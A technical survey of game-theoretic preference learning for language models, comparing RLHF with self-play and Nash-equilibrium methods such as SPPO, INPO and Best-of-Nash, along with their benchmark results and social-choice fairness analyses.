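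Theorem 2.4 shows that a fixed score can miss the minimax winner, but not that it usually will. If a Condorcet winner exists and the reward model scores it highest, strong optimization leads to the same answer as self-play.

The theorem also assumes that the score stays fixed. If a developer keeps collecting comparisons of the current policy's answers and refits the reward model to the latest ones, the model's scores rank answers by their average win rate against that policy, just as self-play does. Swamy and colleagues accept that RLHF or DPO may reach the minimax winner on average if the updates are frequent enough. When preferences are cyclic, updating the score as the policy changes therefore matters more than whether a reward model produces it.

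### Experiments with small games and simulated robots

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on choices among three options and on simulated control tasks. None of the experiments involved a language model. A program computed every preference, so the policy had no learned preference model to exploit, and the experiments did not test reward hacking against one.

The experiments compared SPO with a method that trained a reward model on comparisons and used the same reinforcement learning algorithm. Both methods could request new comparisons throughout training, and the reward model was continually retrained. This is a stronger baseline than standard RLHF, in which the reward model stays fixed. Freezing the reward model partway through training consistently made that method's results worse.

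In the first experiment, the combined preferences of three groups of different sizes formed a cycle among three options. Each group had a preference within only one pair of options and was indifferent about the other two pairs. The same combined win rates could have come from three groups with complete rankings, as in the Condorcet paradox. The researchers trained each policy for 50 million steps and recorded how often it chose each option over the whole run. With SPO, these frequencies almost exactly matched the minimax winner for a range of group sizes. With the reward model, the policy typically settled on one option.

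In theory, the retrained reward model might have reached the minimax winner too, but updating it less often made the policy settle too early, and updating it more often made training unstable. The reward-model policy still usually settled on a single option, even though its bonus for random behavior was 100 times as large as SPO's.

The second experiment used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot on a flat plane. One attempt lost to another if the other ended in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it, so every direction lost to some other direction. The preference function also favored attempts that ended farther from the center, up to a distance of 10. Swamy and colleagues could not compute the exact minimax winner, but by symmetry the winner should end in all directions equally often while staying away from the center.

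In all ten runs, the robot's final position swept around a circle with a radius of about 10 during training, as the theory predicts for the average policy. But the robot covered all directions by changing direction over the course of training, so a policy saved at one moment could produce a robot that mostly walked in one direction.

**Preferences that follow a reward.** The next tests used control tasks with a known reward, and the attempt with the higher total reward always won. A reward model should do well here, because every preference can be explained by a score, but SPO learned as fast or faster. In each test, SPO used about 1 million comparisons and the reward model used 2.5 million, although the researchers had not tried to keep either number low. Both are far more than people could label. By comparison, Christiano and colleagues used 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot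 to do a backflip.

Swamy and colleagues suggest two ways to use SPO when comparisons are expensive. A developer could keep the policy fixed while people label a batch of its answers, or train a preference model on existing comparisons and use it as the judge. Swamy and colleagues did not test learning from a fixed dataset.

They then reversed some of the preferences at random to imitate disagreement and mistakes. They describe SPO in their introduction as more reliable than reward models under such noise, but in the detailed results it did about as well as the reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others.

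This is probably because a reward model combines evidence from many comparisons, which averages out some of the errors. If each label has a probability ε of being wrong, every margin shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2ε). With 30% wrong labels, a certain win becomes a margin of 0.4. The minimax winner stays the same because all the margins shrink by the same factor, but the reward becomes weaker while each comparison remains just as random. SPO averages over the attempts in its queue, but it has no model that retains information from earlier comparisons. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a learned preference model might close the gap.

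The last set of tests used the task mentioned earlier, but required the agent's total reward in the final quarter of an attempt to stay at or below a threshold. An agent that earned reward at a steady rate could therefore collect at most four times the threshold over the whole attempt. SPO consistently exceeded that total by earning reward quickly at first and then slowing down, while the reward-model policy often failed to exceed it.

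This result is weaker evidence against scalar rewards than it may seem. The reward model in the experiment scored each step separately, so it could not represent a rule that applied only to the final quarter. But the program that supplied the preferences gave each complete attempt a single score: its total reward if it obeyed the limit, and a large negative number otherwise. A reward model that scored complete attempts, as reward models for language models usually do with complete answers, could have represented these preferences exactly.

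## How has the game approach been applied to language models, and with what results?

Swamy and colleagues tested self-play only on small games and simulated robots. Munos and colleagues had already pursued the same goal with a language model, in work first released in 2023, and called their approach Nash learning from human feedback. It is named after the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In the preference game, the players are in equilibrium when both use a minimax winner.

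### A game with a KL penalty

The method replaces the reward model with a preference model. Munos and colleagues suggest starting from a language model that can already say which of two answers it prefers, then fine-tuning it on human comparisons. Its predictions are most reliable for answers like those it was trained on, so they add a KL penalty to the game. If one player uses policy π and the other uses π′, the first player receives

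P(π beats π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref),

and the second player tries to make this amount as small as possible. The constant τ plays the role that β plays in ordinary RLHF. Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium.

The penalty also shifts the equilibrium away from the minimax winner. If the reference policy gives A, B and C from the earlier cycle equally often, the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 gives A 20% of the time, B 52% and C 28%, while the minimax winner gives them 29%, 57% and 14%. B beats this equilibrium policy about 54% of the time. With τ = 0.01, B wins only 50.4% of the time.

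To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues use an algorithm called Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that includes Hedge. Each round has two steps:

1. Form an opponent m by mixing the current policy with the reference policy: m(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).
2. Make answers that do well against m more likely: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(η · P(y beats m)).

Here η is the step size, and ∝ means the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The mixture averages the logarithms of the two policies' probabilities. For example, if ητ is 0.5 and an answer has probability 0.4 under the current policy and 0.1 under the reference policy, its probability under the mixture is 0.2 before rescaling.

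The guarantee for plain self-play covers only the average policy, but Nash-MD's final policy approaches the equilibrium π\* of the penalized game, and after T rounds

KL(π\* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

A developer therefore needs to keep only one model. But a small τ weakens the guarantee. The bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 rounds with τ = 0.1 and after 8 million with τ = 0.01.

Nobody can compute the exact mixture over all possible answers, so the practical version samples the opponent's answer from an approximation. It samples another answer from the current policy and uses the preference model's probability that this answer beats the opponent's as the reward.

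Munos and colleagues tested the game approach on summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. They compared 14 policies, including the starting model and one trained with ordinary RLHF. The best Nash-MD policy was trained against a mixture in which the reference policy had a weight of 0.125. It beat the RLHF policy 59.8% of the time and beat each of the other 12. Against the RLHF policy, pure self-play, with a weight of 0, won only 48.9% of the time, and a policy always trained against the reference policy won 15%.

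The 59.8% is the best result from six mixture weights, and the worst won 28%. Munos and colleagues say that the comparison can't show which approach is better, because the RLHF policy learned from a reward model and the others from a preference model, and the two models may have differed in quality. They meant the experiment to show that the method could work in practice.

### Turning the game into a loss

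Later methods avoid reinforcement learning in the same way as DPO, by working backward from an exact solution. Hedge multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends on its win rate, so the logarithm of that factor can serve as a training target. Wu, Sun and colleagues did this in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024). Their method, SPPO, has almost the same name as Swamy and colleagues' SPO but is a different algorithm. It samples answers from the current policy π_t, estimates each answer's win rate against the others, and trains the new policy to minimize

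( log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η · (win rate of y − ½) )².

An answer that wins half the time should keep its probability. With η = 4, one that wins 75% of the time should become e ≈ 2.7 times as likely.

The theoretical version of *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) also relies on each answer's win rate. Accurate win rates are hard to get, so the practical version applies the DPO loss to new answers in each round. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* that this makes it a form of iterative DPO.

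Zhang and colleagues' own method, INPO, needs only to know which of two answers won. For a winner y_w and a loser y_l, let

h = log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − ητ · log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) − (1 − ητ) · log(π_t(y_w)/π_t(y_l)).

Here h measures how far the new policy has moved toward the winner from a mixture of the reference and current policies. The loss is (h − η/2)².

This works without computing win rates because the loss recovers them from individual comparisons when both answers are random samples from the current policy. If y beats y′ with probability p, the loss on that pair alone is lowest when h = η(p − ½). But h is always a number for y minus a number for y′, so it can't match every pair if preferences form a cycle. The best fit instead gets each answer's average over opponents right, and that average is its win rate against the current policy. A Bradley-Terry reward model has a similar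 property. In each round, INPO therefore reduces the preferences to one number per answer, as a reward model does, but it is still a game because the opponent changes from round to round.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the final policy approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/T, like Nash-MD's, if each round finds the exact solution and the policies' log-probabilities stay within a fixed distance of the reference policy's. Their experiments were much less exact, with only three rounds and training on the best and worst of eight answers instead of a random pair. In the notation used here, their step size was 200, so a pair whose winner is certain has a target of h = 100. Reaching that target would change the odds between the two answers by a factor of e^100, so training almost certainly stops far short of it.

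### More opponents, turns and exploration

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the game to many players. In the main version, the opponents are earlier versions of the policy, which should keep the current policy from adapting too closely to the latest one. A single formula covers this method, DPO, SPPO, Direct Nash Optimization and INPO, which differ mainly in their opponents and in how far apart the loss pushes the preferred and rejected answers. The multiplayer update averages an answer's win rates against all the opponents, which equals its win rate against one picked at random, so the method differs less from a two-player game than its name suggests. Another version gives each player a different reward model, but the convergence guarantee doesn't hold for it.

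*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) has the players take turns. One policy, the Leader, answers the prompt. Another, the Follower, sees that answer and tries to give one that people would prefer. In the A, B, C example without a penalty, the Follower would answer A with C, B with A, and C with B. The Leader would then lose 90% of the time with A, 60% with B and 70% with C, so it should always choose B. Unlike the minimax winner, this solution needs no randomness. After training, a user who dislikes the Leader's answer can also ask the Follower for an improved one. In practice, a single model can play both parts if the Follower's prompt contains the Leader's answer and a request to improve it.

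Other work tries to reach the equilibrium in fewer rounds. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, compare how many rounds different methods need before no challenger can win by more than a small margin. Making that margin ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many rounds with SPPO and about ten times as many with some newer methods. They prove that, after an initial phase, the same reduction takes only a fixed number of extra rounds with optimistic multiplicative weights, a version of Hedge based on the assumption that the next round will resemble the last. This method also needs no KL penalty, so it approaches the minimax winner itself.

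The proof assumes that some minimax winner gives every possible answer with positive probability. This assumption fails if one answer loses to all the others, because no minimax winner would ever give that answer. It also fails if one answer beats all the others. Since almost any prompt has terrible answers, the fast rate probably doesn't apply to most real prompts. Where it does apply, the guaranteed rate gets slower as the smallest of these probabilities shrinks.

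A method can also fail because it never samples the best answer. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that the number of samples INPO needs can grow exponentially with 1/τ. INPO compares only answers from its current policy, so it can miss an excellent answer that the reference policy almost never produces. In their worst case with τ = 0.01, INPO has at least a 90% chance of staying far from the equilibrium for its first 1.8 billion samples.

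Their alternative, ENPO, also trains an explorer policy to find answers where the comparisons so far give little information about how good the main policy is. An extra term in the loss keeps each new policy close to the last. ENPO avoids the exponential growth, but the number of comparisons it needs in round t grows roughly as t³. For experiments with language models, Nan and colleagues use a less demanding approximation called DENPO.

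### Results on chat benchmarks

Most of these papers report results on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions. A judge, usually GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent, also GPT-4 Turbo. Because such judges tend to favor long answers, the benchmark also gives a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for differences in length and is shown in the table in percent. The DPO column gives the result for the closest DPO-type method in the same paper.

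| Game method | Starting model | Training signal | Judge | Before | DPO | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on examples | Reward model | GPT-4 Turbo | 16.0 | 28.3 | 37.6 |
| INPO | The same | Preference model | GPT-4 Turbo | 16.0 | 28.5 | 42.6 |
| Multiplayer | Gemma-2-9B-it | Reward model | GPT-5-mini | 50.2 | 54.4 | 57.3 |
| DENPO, best step size | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Reward model | GPT-4 Turbo | 28.6 | 40.8 | 47.9 |
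| Stackelberg Follower | Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Model that compares pairs | GPT-4 | 8.8 | 33.4 | 44.6 |

The game method scores higher in every row, and results on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, are similar. INPO reached 37.8% with the preference model, against 29.6% for iterative DPO and 29.2% for SPPO. In a separate comparison, the multiplayer method reached 52.3%, against 48.0% for INPO and 45.6% for DPO, while SPPO fell slightly below the starting model.

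These models are small by current standards, and the choice of starting model matters more than the method. In the multiplayer paper's evaluation, the open-weight model Qwen3-235B scored 85.0% on AlpacaEval 2.

Zhang and colleagues report length-controlled win rates but not the lengths of the answers. The Stackelberg results suggest that length can change which model leads. The Follower leads the DPO model by 44.6% to 33.4% with length control but trails it by 34.5% to 40.2% without it, which suggests that the DPO model wrote longer answers. The comparison is also confounded because the DPO model was trained on answers and judgments from stronger models, while the Follower's score comes from a second attempt at each question.

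The Follower also became worse at following explicit instructions. On IFEval, which checks requirements that a program can verify, the Follower scored 61.9%, compared with 67.5% for the starting model and 75.2% for the DPO model. The Leader scored 71.7%.

Pásztor and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. They trained it with ordinary RLHF, Nash-MD and their own method, in which a Leader answers first and a Follower answers second, then had the preference model judge the answers. Nash-MD beat RLHF 61% of the time and tied with the Leader, while the Follower beat Nash-MD 59% of the time and the Leader 61% of the time. When they asked the Nash-MD policy to improve its own answers, the new ones won only 49% of the time, so a second attempt alone didn't produce the Follower's gain. But the judge and the training signal came from the same dataset, so they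 could share errors.

### Does the game produce the gains?

Iterative DPO is a useful comparison because it also samples new answers in each round. Zhang and colleagues tested it with the same starting model and judges as INPO. With the reward model as judge, iterative DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12.3 points, and INPO raised it by 21.6. Iterative DPO therefore achieved more than half of INPO's gain without an explicit game. Its 12.3 points include the benefit that any preference training would bring, so they don't show how much new answers alone contribute. But new answers can't explain INPO's 9.3-point lead, because both methods used them.

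Cyclic preferences can't explain INPO's advantage over iterative DPO either, because a scalar reward model's comparisons never form a cycle. The two methods were therefore pursuing much the same goal in this test, and INPO made more progress toward it in three rounds. DENPO and the main multiplayer method also learned from scalar reward models, so their gains don't come from handling cycles.

Switching to a preference model, which can represent cyclic preferences, raised INPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by another 5 points and iterative DPO's by only 0.2. This could mean that INPO makes better use of preferences that no score can represent. But on Arena-Hard, the switch helped iterative DPO more, raising its score by 5.4 points compared with 3.1 for INPO. Preference models may also be more accurate, which would help any method.

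INPO's advantage more likely comes from its loss and its settings. The loss sets a finite target for each pair and keeps the new policy close to both the current policy and the reference policy. Keeping it close to the reference policy accounts for only 1 to 2 points on AlpacaEval 2. Zhang and colleagues also tried five step sizes for INPO, but ran the competing methods using those methods' published code.

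In Nan and colleagues' experiments, the results depended heavily on the step size. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, INPO averaged 45.8% on AlpacaEval 2 over three training runs. A step size eight times larger reduced this to 26.8%, below the starting model's 28.6%. DENPO did best at the larger step size, with 47.9%, but was slightly behind INPO at the original one. Its best result beats INPO's best by only 2.1 points, and DENPO's results had a standard deviation of 1.5 between runs. DENPO differs from INPO in both the explorer and the term that keeps successive policies close, so the experiment doesn't show that exploration caused the improvement.

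The cleanest test of the equilibrium itself involves no training. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) introduces Best-of-Nash, which samples 64 answers from a fixed model, compares every pair with a preference model, and computes the minimax winner among them. The paper also tests picking the answer with the highest average win rate, or Borda score, from the same comparisons. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the results against reference answers for 100 prompts from each dataset, counting a tie as half a win.

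| Dataset | Random answer | Highest Borda score | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from using a good judge to choose among many answers. The equilibrium's lead of 1 to 3 points is weak evidence of a benefit, because with 100 prompts, each point is one prompt won instead of lost.

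Hosseini and colleagues explain why the two rules agree so often. In 73.8% of the samples they checked, the answer with the highest Borda score also beat every other answer, so the minimax winner always gives that answer too. They argue that this reflects the data and doesn't make the equilibrium redundant, because picking the highest average has no guarantee in the remaining samples. That is true, but those samples need not contain a cycle at the top, since one answer may beat all the others without having the highest average. The 73.8% figure is also based on a preference model's judgments, which may contain more or fewer cycles than people's.

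Another test used a reward model and a preference model trained from the same base model on the same comparisons. Picking the answer with the highest reward from 128 samples won 64% of the time, and Best-of-Nash with the preference model won 68%. The two methods differed in both the model and the selection rule, but the selection rule made little difference in the other tests, so the preference model probably accounts for most of the 4-point gap.

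Ordinary benchmarks are also poor tests of the game approach, because they measure a policy's win rate against one fixed opponent instead of its toughest one. In Munos and colleagues' experiment, the RLHF policy and the best Nash-MD policy beat the starting model 99.0% and 98.2% of the time, respectively, and this comparison alone would not have shown the difference between them. Testing the guarantee would require training new policies to beat the finished one, using preferences known to contain cycles. Swamy and colleagues' small games are closer to such a test than any of these experiments with language models.

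### What do the comparisons cost?

The number of pairs to compare grows quadratically with the number of answers, and the 64 answers that Best-of-Nash uses form 2,016 pairs. SPPO's win rates also require a quadratic number of comparisons. INPO uses a knockout tournament to find the best and worst of eight answers with 11 comparisons. Its three rounds used about 20,000 prompts each, which makes roughly 660,000 comparisons, or 1.7 million if it had compared every pair. People could hardly supply that many judgments, so Zhang and colleagues used models as judges throughout.

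Comparing answers with a scalar reward model takes very little compute, because scoring each answer once is enough to compare every pair. This helps explain why several game methods were tested with such a model, although it cannot represent the preference cycles that motivated the game approach.

Best-of-Nash requires no training, so it works with models whose weights the developer can't change, but it must run its comparisons again for every new prompt. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2, it won 50.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% after fine-tuning with Nash-MD and 34.2% for the original model. Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned for only one pass through the data, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. They also proved a limit on how far Best-of-Nash can fall short of the minimax winner, but the proof requires more samples than the inverse of the rarest answer's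 probability, which is astronomically large for a language model.

Nash-MD is available in well-tested open-source software, which is one reason Pásztor and colleagues chose it as a baseline. The 2026 training recipes from NVIDIA and DeepSeek instead give the policy a score for each answer. But if a judge compares the current policy's answers with one another, and each answer's reward is its share of wins, the developer is using the same reward as Swamy and colleagues' self-play, even if the developer doesn't describe the training as a game.

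## When people disagree, which method serves them better?

The benchmarks in the last section mostly used a single judge, so they don't show how a method treats people who want different things. Maximizing a score and finding a minimax winner are both ways of turning many people's choices into one policy. Which one serves people better depends on the developer's goal, which might be the highest average benefit, agreement with the majority, a share of the answers for each group, or the best possible result for whoever does worst.

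### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. In pooled data, the most obvious example is who made each choice. Other examples are the instructions the labeler followed and facts only the labeler knew.

Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users come from high-income families and would rather read something else. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that the information is worth 10 points to each low-income student and costs each high-income student 1 point in wasted time. The average benefit of mentioning the grant is then

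0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points.

But an answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons, so a reward model gives it the lower score. The minimax winner does no better here, because with only two answers it always gives the one that the majority prefers.

More comparisons would not help. If the information were worth only 1 point to a low-income student, the average benefit would be −0.6 points, but the comparisons would look the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the order of average benefits from such data, even with unlimited comparisons. Ranking by average win rate gives the right order if the differences between people follow the same distribution for every answer. The grant doesn't meet this condition because its value varies far more from student to student than the value of ordinary advice.

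The rankings can disagree even when every majority prefers the answer with the higher average benefit. In the earlier example of X, Y and Z, X beat both others 55% of the time and Y beat Z 95% of the time. If X also has the highest average benefit and Z the lowest, the reward model still puts Y first. The minimax winner is then the better choice because it always gives X.

Choosing the winner by average win rate also gives people a reason to lie. In the earlier vote on colors, three people ranked blue first, red second and green last, while two ranked red first, green second and blue last. Red won with seven pairwise votes. If the three had falsely ranked red last, blue would have won with six votes, ahead of green with five and red with four.

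Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy, a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which labelers judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without giving the reward models information about which criterion applied. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. Using the low end of the predicted range as the score cut this to 13% in the better of two versions. Accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

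This works because an answer that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range of scores, some of them very low. But the same caution could hurt a minority. It would also count against the Pell Grant information, because most users slightly dislike it.

### A small change in group sizes

Munos and colleagues argue that the game suits a divided population better than a score does. In their example, three groups each have a firm opinion about one pair of answers and choose at random between the others:

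- Group 1 prefers y₂ to y₁.
- Group 2 prefers y₁ to y₃.
- Group 3 prefers y₃ to y₂.

Each answer beats one rival by a margin equal to the size of the group that prefers it. If the groups are the same size, the answers form a balanced cycle, so all three have the same score and the minimax winner gives each answer a third of the time. The table shows the results when group 1 is one percentage point smaller or larger.

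| Size of groups 1, 2 and 3 | Highest score | Minimax winner's shares of y₁, y₂ and y₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 32.3%, 33.8%, 33.8% | y₁ | 33.8%, 33.8%, 32.3% |
| 33.3% each | Tie | 33.3% each |
| 34.3%, 32.8%, 32.8% | y₂ | 32.8%, 32.8%, 34.3% |

A policy that maximizes the score switches completely from y₁ to y₂, while the minimax winner hardly changes. The switch happens because the average margin of y₁ depends on the difference in size between groups 2 and 1, which changes sign when the groups are equal.

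The switch is much smaller with a KL penalty. In the first row, the Bradley-Terry scores of y₁ and y₂ differ by only about 0.02. If the reference policy gives all three answers equally often and β = 0.1, the trained policy gives y₁ 37% of the time, y₂ 30% and y₃ 33%. The example therefore matters mainly for training with a very small penalty.

Munos and colleagues also say that the near-uniform mixture reflects the diversity of the population, but a minimax winner does not give groups shares in proportion to their size. If group 1 shrinks to 1% and the other two groups have 49.5% each, the same formula gives a minimax winner that answers y₁ and y₂ 49.5% of the time each, and y₃ 1% of the time. Almost half of its answers are y₂, which only 1% of people prefer to anything. It includes y₂ because y₂ narrowly beats y₁. Maximizing the score would select y₁, which seems a better choice for this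 population.

### How much average benefit can a method lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the methods by average benefit. They assume that each person assigns every answer a value u between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model:

P(the person chooses y over y′) = σ(s · (u(y) − u(y′))).

The constant s measures how sharply people distinguish between answers. With s = 4.6, someone comparing the best possible answer with the worst picks the worst 1% of the time. A method's distortion is then

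distortion = highest achievable average value / average value of the trained policy,

taken for the worst possible population and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people could get half of the achievable benefit.

The results depend on the quantity

D(s) = s / (4σ(s) − 2),

which is close to 1 when s is small and close to s/2 when s is large.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
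|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At most D(s)², and at least about s when s is large | Can grow exponentially with s |
| Minimax winner | D(s) | D(s) |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least D(s) | At least D(s) |

With s = 4.6, the minimax winner always achieves at least about 43% of the highest possible average value. Without a KL limit, RLHF is guaranteed only 18%.

No method is perfect, because people's choices only partly show how strongly they feel. A person with a weak preference picks the answer they prefer only slightly more than half the time, while a person with a strong preference picks it nearly always. But the logistic curve relating preference strength to choice probability flattens out, so a very strong preference affects the win rate less than its strength would justify.

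Gölz and colleagues use this to construct a population in which the best answer is impossible to find. Let s be 4.6, and suppose that 18.7% of people value one niche answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 81.3% value the niche answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The first group picks the niche answer 99% of the time and the second picks it 39% of the time, so it wins

0.187 × 0.99 + 0.813 × 0.39 ≈ 50%

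of its comparisons. Every other pair is also tied. The niche answer is worth 0.187 on average and the others only 0.081, but nothing in the data distinguishes it. With many possible answers, any method will probably miss it and lose more than half of the achievable value.

Collecting several comparisons from each person could help by showing that the same people keep choosing the niche answer. Neither RLHF nor the minimax winner uses this information, and Gölz and colleagues proved that the limit of D(s) still applies to both.

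**Why the minimax winner reaches the limit.** Whatever the population, the average win rate of y over y′ satisfies

win rate − ½ ≤ s · (¼ · average value of y − ℓ · average value of y′),

where ℓ = (σ(s) − ½)/s. The numbers ¼ and ℓ are the slope of the logistic curve at zero and its average slope between 0 and s. The same inequality holds for policies. A minimax winner wins at least half the time against every policy, including the one with the highest average value, so the right-hand side can't be negative. The best policy's average value is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) = D(s) times the minimax winner's.

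RLHF has no such direct comparison with the best policy. Its highest-scoring answer only has the best average win rate against the sampled answers. The proof therefore compares both this answer and the best one with the average over sampled answers, and using the inequality twice gives the square of D(s).

**Why a KL limit hurts RLHF.** Consider three answers, F, G and H, again with s = 4.6:

| | Value of F | Value of G | Value of H |
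|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

F beats G 69% of the time, but against H, F wins 4.4% of the time and G wins 4.9%, because the small group strongly prefers G. If 98% of the answers that labelers see are H, comparisons with H dominate the data and the reward model scores G above F. Suppose also that the reference policy gives F and G equally often and almost never gives H. A tight KL limit then keeps H rare, so the main effect of training is to favor either F or G. RLHF favors G, which has about a fifth of the average value of F, whereas the game favors F because it compares the two directly.

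This example requires that labelers see mostly H while the model almost never writes it. Developers usually collect comparisons of answers from some version of the policy, so such a large mismatch is unlikely. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the reference policy. Their bounds also describe the worst-case population, and they did not measure how much value either method loses with real people. The results favor the game if a developer wants a guarantee, but they don't show that it usually serves people better.

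### When does RLHF agree with majorities?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it can rank an answer above one that beats it. They point out that developers usually pay only one labeler to judge each pair. If the data contain exactly one judgment for every pair of answers to a prompt, RLHF always gives the highest score to any answer that wins all its comparisons. If those judgments also form a consistent ranking, RLHF recovers it.

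With one judgment per pair, every pairwise win rate in the data is either 0% or 100%, so an answer's average win rate depends only on how many rivals it beats. Because all wins are the same size, no answer can make up for a narrow loss with a large win elsewhere, as Y did against X.

However, each majority in this theorem is one person's judgment. Suppose a different labeler, chosen at random, judges each pair among X, Y and Z. X wins both its comparisons with probability 0.55 × 0.55, or 30%. Y wins both with probability 0.45 × 0.95, or 43%. RLHF favors whichever answer wins both, so it is more likely to favor Y, although most people prefer X to Y. A reward model also learns from similar answers to other prompts. In effect, it combines many people's judgments, so average win rates, which don't matter in the theorem, can matter again.

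Xiao and colleagues call this agreement with majorities "largely incidental", since it results from saving money on labelers. They suggest collecting several judgments of each pair and training the reward model only on the majority's choice. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which counts how many others an answer beats, so blue would win the color vote instead of red. A developer can therefore match majorities with a single score, as long as one answer beats all the others. The method needs many more labels, and it still cannot represent a cycle.

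### A narrow majority takes everything

Preference collapse occurs when training concentrates on one answer even though a large minority prefers others. Liu and colleagues present the game as a way to avoid it. They proved that, if no two answers tie, the minimax winner gives a single answer exactly when a Condorcet winner exists. Otherwise, it mixes at least three answers.

The minimax winner therefore varies its answers only when preferences among the top answers form a cycle. If 51% of people prefer one answer to every other, it gives that answer every time, and the other 49% never get the answer they prefer. As explained earlier, Liu and colleagues' argument that Condorcet winners are rare applies only to fixed panels. In most of the Best-of-Nash samples, a preference model favored one answer over all the others.

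A KL penalty reduces the collapse for both methods. Suppose that 51% of people prefer the first of two answers and that the reference policy gives both equally often. RLHF with β = 0.1 gives the first answer 60% of the time, and the penalized game with τ = 0.1 gives it 52%. With both constants at 0.01, the shares rise to 98% and 73%. The constants are not directly comparable, because scores and win rates have different scales, but with both methods the variety comes from the penalty.

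Could a different payoff make the game preserve the split? Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, studied games in which a player receives some function of the win rate instead of the win rate itself. Their target was the preference-matching policy,

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Z,

where r is the Bradley-Terry score. With two answers, this policy gives each one as often as people prefer it, so a 51% majority gets 51% of the answers.

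They proved that no smooth payoff based only on pairwise preferences makes this policy the unique solution of the game for every set of preferences. This is easy to see for payoffs that always select a Condorcet winner, including the ordinary win rate. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, the highest-scoring answer beats all the others, so these payoffs always select it.

An exception arises if the payoff can also depend on n, the number of possible answers. A player could receive n − 1 when both answers are the same and otherwise lose an amount equal to the odds of the opponent's answer beating theirs. If 51% of people prefer the first of two answers, the solution is then to give that answer 51% of the time. But for a language model, n is unknown and astronomically large.

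If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the goal is to preserve the split between people, scalar rewards have an advantage over the game. RLHF with β = 1 produces the preference-matching policy if the reference policy gives all answers equally often, as in the earlier example of 75 and 25 labelers. Shi and colleagues credit earlier work with a modified RLHF objective that also produces this policy.

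However, matching preferences is not always a good goal. If 25% of labelers choose the false answer of two by mistake, a policy that matches their preferences gives the false answer 25% of the time. A large number of bad answers can also crowd out a good one. An answer with a score of 5 beats an answer with a score of 0 more than 99% of the time, but if there are 1,000 answers with a score of 0, the matching policy gives the good one only 13% of the time.

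Sometimes no single answer beats all the others, but each answer in some group beats every answer outside it. The smallest such group is called the Smith set. Shi and colleagues also found that the minimax winner never gives an answer outside this set, even if a preference model gets the size of every majority wrong. The model must still get the direction of each majority right, and swapping the two answers being compared must always reverse the result. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee this reversal.

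### Other ideals of fairness

Some methods try to protect minorities directly. In max-min training, such as MaxMin-RLHF, developers divide people into groups with similar preferences, fit a reward model for each group, and train the policy to maximize the average reward of whichever group does worst. A minimax winner, despite the similar name, is chosen to do as well as possible against the strongest competing policy, and this may not help the worst-off group.

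Xiao and colleagues propose a different ideal, called group preference matching. A developer would divide people into groups whose preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, find the preference-matching policy for each group, and average these policies, weighted by group size. They proved that this average doesn't depend on how the developer divides people, and that ordinary RLHF doesn't always produce it. They suggest approximating the average by giving each answer as often as people rank it first.

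The color vote shows how much these goals differ. Suppose each person values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their last at 0.

| Goal | Policy | Average value for the three | Average value for the two | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Always red | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Minimax winner | Always blue | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
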